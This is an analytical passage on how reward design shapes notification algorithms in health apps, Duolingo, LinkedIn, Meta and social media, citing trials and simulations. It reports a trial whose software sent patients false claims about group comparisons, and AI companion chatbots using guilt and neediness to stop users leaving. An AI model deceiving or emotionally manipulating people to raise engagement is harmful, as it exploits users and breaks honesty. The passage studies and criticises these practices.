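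A few openings could still matter. Someone who finds a less salty bread through one search eats less sodium at every breakfast. But most of the benefit then comes from the first few useful searches, and the bandit gets the same reward when someone opens the app for the fortieth time and learns nothing. The argument that engagement comes first justifies rewarding openings at the start of a programme but gives little reason to keep doing so for six months.

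The argument is more plausible for LowSalt4Life 2 than for myBPmyLife, which sent its diet messages at set times of day. A notification on arrival at a shop comes when a search could change what someone buys. *The ManageHF Just-in-Time Adaptive Mobile App Interventions to Promote Self-Management* (2026) describes a trial that used similar shop and restaurant messages for people with heart failure. The trial stopped early with 62 participants, too few to show whether the messages worked.

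LowSalt4Life 2 is larger and has finished. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *LowSalt4Life*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists an enrolment of 410 but no outcomes, and the team does not appear to have published any yet. Gonzalez and colleagues' performance results for the algorithm come from simulations that scored it by how many app openings it lost compared with the best possible policy, so they don't show whether it reduces salt intake.

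The trial's main result won't show this either. According to the registry entry, the primary and secondary outcomes cover the first two months, when the app sends a notification on a random 80% of arrivals. The bandit starts only after that, for roughly 100 people, or half of the notification group. The other half stays on the 80% rule.

The first two months can still test whether prompted openings help, because half of the participants have the app without these notifications, a comparison that myBPmyLife lacked. If notifications increase openings but sodium falls no further than with the app alone, the extra openings aren't doing much to lower sodium. The later months could test the bandit the same way if the team also measured sodium then. But in the pilot, changes in 24-hour sodium varied by about 1,500 mg from person to person. With that much variation, comparing two groups of 100 people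 would reliably detect only differences of about 600 mg a day or more, roughly twice what the whole myBPmyLife package achieved.

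## Walking and tooth-brushing trials that reward the behaviour itself

Walking and tooth-brushing are easier to record than eating. A wristband counts steps and an electric toothbrush times each session, so designers can base the software's reward on the behaviour they want to change. The software would then receive as much reward for a participant like Ruth, who manages without the app, as for one who opens it every day.

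One problem from the office example remains, because today's step count doesn't show whether a message will make later ones less effective. Several of these trials have tried to estimate that effect.

### Walking suggestions that wore off

HeartSteps is a series of trials of an app that suggests short walks. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) summarises the first trial, which followed 44 healthy but sedentary adults for 42 days. Five times a day, the app randomly sent a walking suggestion (30% of the time), a suggestion to break up sitting (30%) or nothing (40%). The proximal outcome was the number of steps taken in the next half hour.

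*Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, a trial protocol, reports that activity suggestions in an earlier trial raised step counts by 24% on average, but mostly at the beginning. In DIAMANTE, a six-week study of students, the effect of motivational texts faded in the same way. An average over the whole trial therefore overstates the effect of a suggestion near the end, as would a bandit that treated all 42 days alike.

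Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, used existing data from 37 participants to design a learning algorithm for the second trial. They found that a suggestion had less immediate effect on people who had recently received many messages, and that these people also walked less later. The algorithm therefore needed some record of recent messages.

### Dosage and delayed effects in HeartSteps

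The second trial gave the app to people with mildly raised blood pressure for 90 days. The reward was the logarithm of the steps taken in the 30 minutes after each decision point, so an increase from 100 to 200 steps counts as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000.

Liao and colleagues summarised recent messages in a single number, the dosage *X*, which starts at zero:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = 0.95 *X*ₜ + *E*ₜ₊₁

Here *E* is 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision point, and 0 otherwise. Each message adds 1, and its contribution shrinks by 5% at every later decision point. Someone who got a message at all five daily decision points for a week would reach a dosage of about 17. Two days without messages would bring it down to 10.

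The algorithm then estimates how much future walking the app gives up by sending a suggestion now. Let *H*(*x*, 1) be the expected total of later rewards, discounted by γ, if the app sends a suggestion at dosage *x*, and *H*(*x*, 0) the same total if it stays silent. The correction is the difference:

η(*x*) = γ*H*(*x*, 0) − γ*H*(*x*, 1)

The app sends the suggestion with a probability equal to the chance that the immediate gain is larger than this loss:

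Pr( *f*(*s*)ᵀβ > η(*x*) )

The list *f*(*s*) describes the current situation, including location, dosage and recent use of the app. The algorithm learns the weights β, which turn that list into an estimated gain in reward. If η is zero, this is an ordinary bandit using Thompson sampling. The team kept the probability between 10% and 80% so that the software would keep exploring.

Suppose the estimated gain from a suggestion is 0.10, or about 10% more steps, with a standard error of 0.10. A bandit would send it with a probability of 84%, but the limit lowers this to 80%. If the person has had many messages lately and η is 0.15, the probability drops to 31%.

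Ordinary walking also changes over three months, for example with the weather, and this could distort the estimated gain. To prevent this, the model multiplies the gain by *A* − π, where *A* is 1 if the app sent a suggestion and 0 if it didn't, and π is the probability it had set for sending one. This factor averages to zero in every situation, so a poor prediction of how much someone walks without a suggestion doesn't bias the estimate, provided the gain has the form the model assumes.

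The estimate of *H* is cruder. Every night, the software solves a simplified planning problem in which messages affect the future only by changing the dosage, and averages the answer with one calculated from the first trial. Liao and colleagues simplified the problem because one participant provides so little data. But dosage starts at zero and takes about 12 days to level off when messages are sent randomly at a steady rate. Some of dosage's apparent effect in the first trial could therefore be the novelty of the app wearing off, in which case sending fewer messages wouldn't make them effective again.

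In simulations, the algorithm earned more total reward than an ordinary bandit for 29 of the 37 participants. The average improvement of 29.8 over 450 decision points is roughly 7% more steps in each half hour, if the reward uses the natural logarithm of steps. But the simulated people responded to dosage exactly as in the algorithm's model, so the result can't show whether real people do.

In early data, eight real participants took an average of 125 more steps in the half hours after decision points than in their first week, when they had the wristband but not the app. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the suggestions, let alone from the algorithm.

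Two of the eight cases revealed faults. One participant's estimated gain fell below zero, but the app kept sending suggestions with a probability between 20% and 40%, or one to two a day. Another participant responded strongly at first, but the effect began to fall around 10 July. The algorithm didn't start sending fewer suggestions until about 16 July, some 30 decision points later. Liao and colleagues concluded that the correction reacted too slowly and began revising it.

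### A cost inside the reward

The team behind Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well, dealt with delayed effects more simply. They kept a bandit and put the cost of prompting into its reward. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the outcome they care about as brushing quality:

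*Q* = min(*B* − *P*, 180)

*B* is the number of seconds the person brushed and *P* the number of seconds they pressed too hard. The cap of 180 keeps the software from encouraging people to brush for ever longer. The bandit learns from a surrogate reward, which is quality minus a cost:

*R* = *Q* − *C*

If the app sends no prompt, *C* is zero. If it sends one, the cost has two parts:

- 100 if the person has been brushing well (average quality above 111 seconds) and has received prompts at more than about half of recent decision points
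- another 100 if the person has received prompts at more than about 80% of recent decision points, however well they brush

Both averages cover the past week, or 14 decision points, and give more weight to recent decision points. The researchers set the lower threshold for good brushers because they expected that group to find prompts annoying sooner.

Suppose a participant, Omar, has averaged a brushing quality of 115 seconds over the past week. Tonight he will score 120 with a prompt and 110 without. Another participant, Nadia, averages 40 seconds and will score 60 with a prompt.

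| Person | Share of recent prompts | Prompt tonight | *Q* | *C* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 0.40 | Yes | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Omar | 0.60 | Yes | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Omar | 0.60 | No | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Omar | 0.85 | Yes | 120 | 200 | −80 |
| Nadia | 0.60 | Yes | 60 | 0 | 60 |

At a share of 0.60, the prompt improves Omar's brushing by 10 seconds but lowers the reward from 110 to 20, so the bandit learns to stop prompting people like him for a while. Nadia can get more prompts before any penalty applies. Once a penalty does apply, a prompt is worth sending only if it adds at least 100 seconds, which it could hardly do unless the person would otherwise have skipped the session. In practice, the bandit cuts back less abruptly because it fits a straight-line model to these rewards, which turns the sudden step into a slope.

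Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that future trials apply a fixed penalty to every message, whereas Oralytics penalises messages only when they have been frequent. The Oralytics approach fits the idea that people tire of prompts gradually and recover, but it also means that an occasional useless prompt carries no penalty.

Trella and colleagues still judge a policy by the total of *Q*, not *R*. The cost *C* is a guess about future brushing, which the trial later records. If too many prompts make Omar ignore the app, his later values of *Q* will fall, and subtracting *C* as well would count the same loss twice. It would also lower the score of a policy that sent many prompts without tiring anyone. The designers chose the two weights of 100, so they could change a score based on *R* by changing the weights, without anyone brushing differently.

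They chose the weights by simulating trials with 72 users. In every version, the bandit with no penalty did worst, even though the researchers scored it on brushing quality alone. That supports including some penalty, but the simulation favoured this result because its users lost interest in prompts when they crossed the same thresholds that trigger the penalty. The simulations also drew on the brushing records of only 13 people, none of whom had received prompts, so the researchers had to assume how well prompts would work. When they assumed that users lost interest only slightly, the extra penalty for good brushers lowered average quality, because it prevented prompts that would have helped.

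### What the Oralytics trial found

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on the real trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. It enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each, with two decision points a day. An engineering fault spoiled seven patients' data. Each week, the software updated a single policy for all patients, because 140 decision points per person give it little to learn from. In later simulations based on the trial, sharing data this way improved brushing quality by only about a third of a second per session compared with separate policies (69.7 against 69.4).

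The researchers tested whether the bandit had learned anything real or had just followed random fluctuations. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in that situation, then compared the bandit's estimates with those from the actual trial. It had learned that prompts help in the evening when someone has been brushing for only about 28 seconds, has had few prompts and didn't open the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts don't help in the morning when someone has been brushing for about 100 seconds, has had prompts nearly half the time and opened the app the day before. In another situation, the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

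This pattern is sensible and close to what the designers had hoped for, but it is only evidence about the bandit's estimates. The team left the main analysis of whether prompts improved brushing for a separate paper, and the trial did not use measurements of tooth decay or gum disease as a reward.

Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, later found a timing fault in the same trial that no reward could have fixed. They analysed 69 participants and 9,660 half-day windows. The app sent a prompt in 34.3% of windows, far below the 95% that a bandit rewarded for app use would have chosen in the blood-pressure example. But it timed prompts by the usual brushing hours participants had given at the start, and they didn't keep to those hours. Participants brushed before the prompt in 47.6% of the 1,808 windows that had both. When the prompt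 came first, they brushed an average of 2.2 hours later.

A prompt that arrives after brushing can't improve that session, so late prompts make prompting look less useful than it could be. The bandit couldn't learn to send them earlier because it chose only whether to send a prompt, not when. Gullapalli and colleagues have since built a method that updates each person's expected brushing time from recent sessions. In earlier tests, it placed more prompts shortly before brushing, and preliminary results from an ongoing randomised trial agree.

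### Bandits that model habituation and recovery

HeartSteps and Oralytics both add a correction to a bandit that otherwise treats responses as stable. The newer ROGUE framework ("reducing or gaining unknown efficacy") models the loss of interest directly. It gives each type of message its own state, which changes when the software sends that message and changes back when it doesn't. The expected reward depends on this state and on a fixed effect of the message. One message can therefore recover while the software uses another, whereas the HeartSteps dosage counts all messages together.

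A small example shows why recovery matters. Suppose a fresh message adds 100 steps, each use cuts its effect by 30%, and each silent decision point restores half of the lost effect. Sending it at 12 decision points in a row adds about 329 steps in total, with only about 2 from the last message. Sending it at every other one of those points adds about 497 steps with half as many messages. An ordinary bandit would send the message every time, because even the last one adds slightly more steps than silence.

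In *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025) combined this framework with Thompson sampling. They proved that the total shortfall against a policy that knows every person's true responses grows no faster than *T*^(3/4), where *T* is the number of decision points. The bound on the average shortfall per decision therefore shrinks slowly, and halving it takes 16 times as many decisions. They also set a minimum probability for each option, so that researchers can still estimate the effects of messages afterwards. On data from two micro-randomised trials, one about physical activity and one about bipolar disorder, the method lost less reward than existing algorithms.

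The proof assumes that the designers know the rule by which interest fades and recovers, though not how strongly each person responds. That is a strong assumption about people. Software that models habituation also pauses messages only to make later ones work better. Someone who dislikes every message but walks after each one would show no habituation, so the software would keep sending messages.

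### PEARL and the missing option of silence

The largest of these trials, PEARL, tested whether learning beats simpler ways of choosing messages. Lee and colleagues, most of them at Google, randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. The control group got no messages, and the other three got one a day from the same collection. Messages were chosen at random for one group, by a fixed rule based on a survey of what kept each person from exercising for another, and by a bandit algorithm for the third.

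The bandit chose among six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and two delivery times, 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. It followed its best estimate 70% or 80% of the time and otherwise picked at random. The reward was the relative change in a person's steps over the next 24 hours, compared with their average from the month before the trial, matched for time of day and for weekday or weekend. If someone usually takes 5,000 steps and now takes 5,500, the reward is 0.1.

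This longer window gives less credit than the half hour in HeartSteps to messages that only change when someone walks. Someone who takes their evening walk at three o'clock because of a message has not walked any more that day. A half-hour reward would count the whole walk as a gain, but over 24 hours the missing evening walk would mostly cancel it out. The 24-hour reward is also noisier, because it includes everything else the person does that day.

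The main analysis covered 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled, although the paper reports 68%. They averaged 5,618 steps a day before the trial.

| Comparison | Difference in month one (steps a day) | Difference in month two | Adjusted p-value in month two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit against control | +296 | +210 | not prespecified |
| Bandit against random | +218 | +147 | 0.195 |
| Bandit against fixed rule | +238 | +135 | 0.195 |
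| Random against control | +78 | +63 | 0.602 |
| Fixed rule against random | −20 | +12 | 0.883 |

In month one, the bandit group clearly walked more than each of the others. But Lee and colleagues had named four comparisons in month two as their main test, and none was statistically significant. The bandit group's difference from the control group in month two had an unadjusted p-value of 0.012, but that comparison wasn't one of the four. The bandit probably helped for a month and may have gone on helping a little. It's unclear whether its effect was fading, because the margin of error around the estimated decline of 0.6 steps a day includes an increase.

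The analysis also left out 43% of participants, because it required people to have been walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day beforehand and to keep wearing the wristband. By the end, it included 59% of the bandit group and 55% of the control group. If the people who dropped out of the control group differed from those who stayed, this could have shifted the comparison in either direction. The comparison between the bandit and random-message groups is safer, because they lost more similar shares of people.

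The random messages produced no detectable gain over no messages at all, so many of them probably did nothing for the people who received them. The bandit had to send a message every day. It could learn that a 3 p.m. message about planning worked better than a 6 a.m. message about stairs, but not that both were worse than sending nothing. If it could also have sent nothing, it might have learned which people needed no message, or on which days. Lee and colleagues suggest that future versions could vary how often messages are sent.

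Participants could also give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The bandit used the past week's ratings to help predict how someone would respond, but they were not among its most important inputs. Ratings were not part of the reward, so the bandit would still favour a message that people disliked if it made them walk more. In this trial, the ratings and the reward mostly agreed. The bandit sent more messages about people's ability to exercise than the random group received, and these were also among the best rated. Messages about physical surroundings were unpopular, partly because they assumed that people had pavements or stairs nearby.

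### What monitoring can catch

A learning algorithm can go wrong while a trial is running, so someone has to monitor it. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, describe how they did this in Oralytics and in MiWaves, a 30-day trial with 122 cannabis users aged 18 to 25.

The most urgent checks were for too many or too few messages, and for message-sending probabilities outside the permitted range. They found neither problem in either trial. Less urgent checks were for crashes, missing or malformed data, and failed updates. If the Oralytics software broke down, the app used a schedule of prompts stored on the phone, or the system sent a prompt with 50% probability at each decision point. These backups were needed because the algorithm went down twice, affecting 23 participants the first time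 and 24 the second.

The checks and the staff caught some serious errors. On the first day of MiWaves, the team removed several fraudulent participants but the algorithm kept them on its list, and one person got the decision meant for another. Early in Oralytics, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another part of the system had sent some phones an empty schedule before the algorithm's output was ready. A fault like this could ruin a trial, since researchers might conclude that prompts don't work even though many people never got them.

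Trella and colleagues explicitly limit learning failures to technical faults such as malformed inputs. All these checks test whether the software does what its designers intended, but not whether the reward tracks health. MiWaves, for example, rewarded something other than the behaviour it was meant to change. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the programme's aim as reducing cannabis use, but the reward was a score from 0 to 3 that rose with engagement (*reBandit*, 2024). The designers chose this reward because researchers need engaged participants to assess afterwards whether the programme works.

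Recent cannabis use was one of the algorithm's inputs but not part of its reward. The algorithm would get a low reward from a participant who stopped using cannabis and lost interest in the app, and the highest reward from one who used cannabis daily and engaged fully with the app. Software that learned to favour the second outcome would pass every check on message counts, probabilities and crashes, and participants might not complain. Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues (2025), in *It felt more real*, found that participants generally liked the timing and frequency of the messages, which is good evidence that the burden was low but not that cannabis use fell.

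Zhao recommends that monitoring after launch also cover outcomes, including those for subgroups. MiWaves asked participants about cannabis use twice a day, so staff could have done a simple version of this by checking whether people used less cannabis in weeks of high engagement, when the reward was high. Missing answers from people who had stopped using the app would have made the comparison hard to interpret, but a weak or reversed relationship would have been a warning.

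### What steps and brushing seconds leave out

Even a reward based on the behaviour itself covers only part of what matters. A step count misses swimming and most strength training, and a wristband can mistake arm movements for steps. The brushing quality score doesn't account for where the brush goes, so two minutes on the front teeth score as well as two minutes on all of them. Trella and colleagues considered rewarding even coverage of the mouth, but in a pilot the toothbrush recorded it in only about 82% of sessions. The reward also keeps rising up to 180 seconds of brushing, although dentists recommend 120. Neither measure covers what people do after the reminders end.

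An interruption lowers these rewards only if it later reduces walking or brushing, so somebody who resents the prompts but brushes anyway looks the same in the data as somebody who welcomes them. The rewards also ignore how a message gets its result. In *A Reinforcement Learning System to Encourage Physical Activity in Diabetes Patients*, Hochberg, Feraru and colleagues (2016) describe an early trial with 27 patients in which software chose each day between criticism, praise, praise comparing the patient with others, and no message. They write that the messages "did not necessarily reflect reality." Patients could read that they exercised more than the average person in their group, although there were no groups. This message was followed by the largest increase in activity, though it stopped working when repeated day after day. Because the reward didn't depend on whether a message was true,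 it favoured sending this one whenever it increased activity.

That trial's reward caused another problem because it divided the minutes of activity on one day by the minutes on the day before. A patient who walks 25 minutes every day scores 1 each time. One who alternates between 10 and 40 minutes walks the same total but scores 4 and 0.25 alternately, averaging more than 2. This may help explain why praise seemed to work better the day after criticism. If criticism lowered activity, a return to normal the next day would look like a large gain. PEARL avoided this by comparing each day with a fixed baseline.

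The patients who got the personalised messages had a larger reduction in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over several months. Few of these trials have measured such a distant outcome. The evidence is weak, though, because the control group had only seven patients, who started with worse blood sugar, and doctors could change anyone's medication during the trial.

Despite these gaps, steps and brushing seconds are much harder than app openings to raise without doing the person any good. An intriguing headline can get someone to open an app for two seconds without getting them to brush their teeth. In myBPmyLife, diet messages raised app use without improving recorded food choices. Unless arm movements are miscounted as steps, a step reward rises only when someone walks, and walking does most inactive people some good whatever prompted it.

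The same property makes these rewards slow to learn from. PEARL analysed about 1,900 people per group and still couldn't determine whether its bandit beat random messages in the second month. With 100 people per group, the margin of error on its comparison with the control group would have been around 680 steps a day, more than twice the largest gain it found. App openings give a far clearer signal to a small team that wants its software to improve within weeks, which is a large part of their appeal.

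## Commercial notifications that reward the return visit

Companies with hundreds of millions of users have far less trouble with noisy data than PEARL did. LinkedIn can detect a change of a quarter of a percent in visits within a week. It could probably learn from quite noisy measures of what people gain from the site, but like most commercial apps it rewards its software for visits and clicks, because its business depends on them. A common defence is that software designed to maximise visits over months or years should learn to treat users well, because people who get annoying notifications switch them off or leave.

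### Duolingo's sleeping, recovering bandit

Duolingo sends learners a daily reminder to practise, and it used to pick the wording at random from a pool of pre-written messages. In *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, Yancey and Settles (2020) replaced the random choice with a bandit algorithm whose reward is a completed lesson. Duolingo's *Hi, it’s Duo* explains the algorithm for the public.

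An ordinary bandit would have worked poorly for two reasons. First, some messages suit only some learners, such as messages about a streak (the number of days in a row that someone has practised). An option that is unavailable on a given day is called "sleeping". Second, a message loses some of its effect after a learner sees it and regains it later, a pattern Duolingo confirmed in data on about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days.

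The algorithm first scores each message against the other messages that the same kind of learner could have received. Learners with long streaks finish a lesson on most days, whichever message they get. If 61% of them finish one after a streak message and 60% after the alternatives, the streak message scores (61 − 60)/60, or about 0.02. If a message for people who have drifted away gets 11% of them to finish a lesson, against 10% for the alternatives, it scores 0.10. Ranking by raw completion rates would have put the streak message first.

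The algorithm then lowers the score *s* of any message the learner has seen recently:

adjusted score = *s* − *c* × 0.5^(*d*/*h*)

Here *d* is the number of days since the learner last saw the message, *c* is the size of the penalty and *h* is the number of days the penalty takes to halve. With invented values of 0.04 for *c* and 10 for *h*, a message that scores 0.05 drops to about 0.013 the day after use. Its score stays below that of a message scoring 0.03 until day 10, when the two are equal, and is higher after that. The algorithm then picks a message at random, with better odds for higher scores, so it keeps trying lower-scoring messages too.

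In a live test against a strong baseline, the bandit raised daily active users by 0.5% and new-user retention by 2%. Duolingo also reports that more learners completed lessons more often.

The penalty resembles the one in Oralytics, which makes the algorithm more likely to send nothing. But Duolingo's bandit chooses only the wording, so its penalty makes it more likely to send a different message, and a learner who is sick of reminders still gets one. The company jokes that most people have swiped a reminder away and "probably felt a bit guilty". If a message gets a learner to do a lesson by making them feel guilty, it still earns the full reward, as the sad pet on the water bottle would.

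### How far a completed lesson stands for learning

A completed lesson is a better reward than an opened app because finishing one requires answering some exercises. Duolingo cites an independent study in which the number of completed lessons was the strongest predictor of learning gains. But, like the research linking health-app use to better health, that finding may partly reflect motivation. It also can't show how much someone gains from the extra lesson a reminder prompts, which might be a quick late-night review to save a streak.

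The company ran into this problem when it judged changes to the whole app by counting sessions. Duolingo's *Time Spent Learning Well* describes how the count favoured people who ground through short, easy exercises. In 15 minutes, a learner might finish five easy sessions or three hard ones, and the five looked better. Counting total minutes instead gave too much weight to a small group of very studious users, so Duolingo aimed for a larger share of learners spending at least 15 minutes a day. It then noticed that some of those minutes taught more than others, and settled on this measure:

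Time Spent Learning Well = minutes on the path + 0.5 × minutes in other lessons

The path is the main sequence of lessons, where new material appears. Fifteen minutes there now count in full, while fifteen minutes of matching games count as 7.5. Duolingo also changed its points system because learners had been gaming it. It based its monthly challenge on quests instead of points, since people could collect points in bulk in the last few days, and it raised the points for path lessons. The full version of that points increase added about 1.8 million minutes a day.

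This is an improvement, but the measure still counts time. Duolingo found that making the path longer always raised it. The company says this is because learners enjoy fresh material, which may well be right, but padding could also raise the number. Its researchers test what people have learned, but those studies are too slow to decide the company's daily experiments. The new measure also has a different purpose from the bandit's reward. Duolingo can use it to judge whether a change to the app was worth keeping, but a bandit that counts completed lessons would still give a two-minute review and a hard new lesson the same reward.

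IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn* reports that Duolingo often faced trade-offs between learning and engagement. The company's slogan is "they can't learn if they churn", meaning that people who leave the app can't learn from it. As with opening a blood-pressure app, this argument for engagement gets weaker over time, since users may come to open the app mostly to protect their streak.

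### How LinkedIn trains from logs

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) covers LinkedIn notifications that can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. These sit in a queue for each user, and every few hours LinkedIn's software decides whether to send the top one or send nothing.

The older system predicted a user's chance of visiting with and without the notification, and sent it if the relative increase passed a threshold. A rise from 10% to 12% is a 20% increase, while a rise from 80% to 82% is only 2.5%, so with a threshold of 10% the system would not notify the frequent visitor. Engineers had to tune the threshold through live experiments that took one to three weeks. With a threshold of zero, the system would have sent every notification with any expected short-term benefit. Yuan and colleagues expected this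 to annoy people and reduce later visits.

Their replacement rewards each visit and adds up later visits with a discount factor, so the software can learn when not to send a notification. They trained it offline, from stored records instead of live trial and error, because a half-trained policy might pester real users. The records covered one week and a small percentage of users. The old system had made some of its choices at random that week so that the data included alternatives. But offline training is unreliable. In a simulation, only 38 of 128 policies trained this way beat the policy that had generated the data, so the team needed a way to screen policies before releasing one.

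In a week-long live test, the chosen policy raised visits by 0.30% while sending 3.49% fewer notifications. People unfollowed types of notification 4.37% less often, mostly because they received fewer notifications. Unfollows per notification fell by only about 0.9%. Defenders of long-term optimisation would predict the combination of fewer notifications and slightly more visits, but Yuan and colleagues note that a week is too short to show whether the gain lasts.

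Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the trade-off into the reward itself:

reward = *w*₁ × visits + *w*₂ × predicted chance of a click − *w*₃ × (1 if sent)

The weights determine how much a notification must be expected to achieve before the software sends it. Suppose a visit is worth 1, a click is worth 0.1, and each notification carries a penalty of 0.03. A notification that adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a visit and has a 20% chance of a click scores 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.01, so the software sends it if it ignores later effects. With a penalty of 0.05, the score would be negative and the software wouldn't send it. LinkedIn sets the weights without users' involvement, based on past experiments and on analyses linking each measure to the company's long-term goals.

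A penalty on volume doesn't guarantee restraint either. The team tested two versions of the algorithm against the existing system.

| Measure | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | no clear change | +0.24% |
| People visiting in a week | −0.69% | +0.18% |
| Notifications sent | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Click rate | −7.79% | +2.26% |

The uncorrected version sent more notifications, and fewer people came back. The old logs contain few examples of some choices, such as sending another notification to a person who has already had many, so the software has to estimate the value of those choices from little data. Some estimates are too high, and an algorithm that picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick those. The correction, called conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of choices that are rare in the data. Without it, estimation errors would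 have led to worse notifications even if the reward had measured exactly what users cared about.

### A year of fewer notifications on Facebook

The best-known evidence for looking further ahead is a Facebook experiment in which some users got only a few notifications, described by the company's data scientists in a post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). At first, these users seemed to be more satisfied but to use Facebook less. The team suspected that satisfied users would eventually come back more, so it kept the experiment running for a year. Use began "inching back up", and by the end people with fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the others. The data scientists attribute this to people opening the app more often of their own accord when they were interrupted less.

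This change would have failed an ordinary test lasting one or two weeks. Even a year might be too short for software that adds up its rewards. If use were 2% lower in the first quarter, 1% lower in the second, level in the third and 1% higher from then on (figures invented for illustration), total use would still be down after a year and would break even only after 18 months. Very few notification systems train or test over a period that long. Facebook discovered the long-term effect because people decided on a hunch to wait, not because an algorithm found it.

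Instagram got some of the same benefit faster by changing what its model predicts. Meta's *Machine learning helps Instagram improve notifications* (2022) explains that the older model for a daily digest of stories estimated how likely someone was to click. Very active people click a lot, but they would have opened Instagram anyway. The new model, like the office app, compares sending a notification with sending nothing, and estimates how much activity the notification adds. Meta (2022) reports that this substantially cut the number sent with no decline in engagement.

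A later change penalises notifications that repeat the same author or type of content. According to Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025), it significantly reduced daily volume and raised the click rate. The lower volume is the more convincing result, because the click rate can rise without any extra clicks. If someone clicks on two out of ten notifications and the app drops four they would have ignored, the rate rises from 20% to 33%. Clicks also still matter at Facebook, where the predictions listed in Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* include the chance that a person will click.

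In all these cases, users got fewer interruptions, and they probably welcomed that. But Meta counted the Facebook experiment as a success partly because people used Facebook more. That is fine for someone who enjoys keeping up with friends, but someone trying to spend less time on Facebook may find the gentler system harder to resist, because it gives them less reason to turn notifications off.

### Suggested breaks that raise use

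Social media apps also remind people to stop. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, asked why a company that profits from use would do this, and built a model in which breaks raise long-term engagement. It borrows the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. The rate of use, λ, plays the predator and interest, *z*, the prey:

dλ/dt = β*z*λ(1 − *p*) − αλ

d*z*/dt = γ*z*(1 − *z*) − δ*z*λ(1 − *p*)

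Each time a user asks for another item, the app suggests a break with probability *p* and otherwise shows an item. Good recommendations increase use at rate β as long as interest is high, while the habit fades at rate α. Interest recovers at rate γ (not the discount factor here), and each item shown reduces it at rate δ. Breaks slow use for a while and let interest recover.

Over time, the two quantities settle down, and the long-run rate of use is highest when

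*p* = 1 − 2α/β, or zero if that is negative.

The table works this out for three invented users, with γ/δ set to 10.

| α/β | Requests without breaks | Best break rate | Requests with breaks | Items shown with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 60% | 12.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 20% | 6.25 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0% | 4 | 4 |

The app draws in the first user most strongly, and breaks help her in some ways. Her interest settles at 0.5 instead of 0.2, and she sees 5 items instead of 8. But she also checks the app for something new 12.5 times instead of 8. Breaks are therefore an improvement if she wanted to scroll less, but not if she wanted to stop reaching for her phone.

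The result also depends on what counts as engagement. Saig and Rosenfeld count interactions (λ in their equations), including requests that the app answers with a break. If they counted items shown instead, the best break rate would be zero for every user, because breaks always reduce that number in their model. A company paid per ad view might therefore have no reason to suggest breaks, even if it planned far ahead.

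In simulations using film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, the learned breaks raised engagement by 5.98%. The simulated users behaved much as the model assumes, so this tests the algorithm more than the theory. The paper proposes a close link between long-term engagement and wellbeing but doesn't measure wellbeing. The two could differ for the third user, who gets no breaks because they would lower her use. The policy would not interrupt her even if she were using the app to avoid going to bed.

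### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

The long-term argument works when harm to users reduces their visits. An irritated LinkedIn member mutes notifications, and a policy that counts future visits learns to send fewer to people like that. The argument fails for people who keep coming back to something they would rather use less. They generate the same visit data as satisfied users, and only another measure, such as what users say they want, could distinguish the two groups.

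AI companions, chatbots such as Replika that act as a friend or partner, are a hard test because some users are very attached to them. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) cites an earlier finding that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) analysed 1,200 real farewells on six companion apps and found that the apps answered 37% of them with an emotionally manipulative message. The Star's *Harvard researchers just documented how AI emotionally manipulates people* (2025) gives examples of the six tactics, which include guilt ("You're leaving already?") and neediness ("Please don't leave, I need you!").

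The researchers then tested such messages in four preregistered experiments with 3,300 American adults in total. The messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That was the largest effect, not the typical one, and 14 times a very short stay can still be short. More troubling, the extra engagement was driven by curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. In a log of session lengths, someone who sends three more messages to object to being guilt-tripped looks the same as someone who is enjoying the conversation.

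The study doesn't show that reinforcement learning produced these messages. The companies may have written them into the chatbots' instructions, or the models may have learned them from fiction and online conversations. But software rewarded for time in the app would learn to keep using any tactic that works this well.

Considering the longer term might discourage companies from using these tactics. A later summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports that, in the final experiment, the tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app and speak badly of it, and made the company seem more open to legal action. People don't always leave when they say they will, though. European and Californian rules on addictive design could make the legal risk more concrete.

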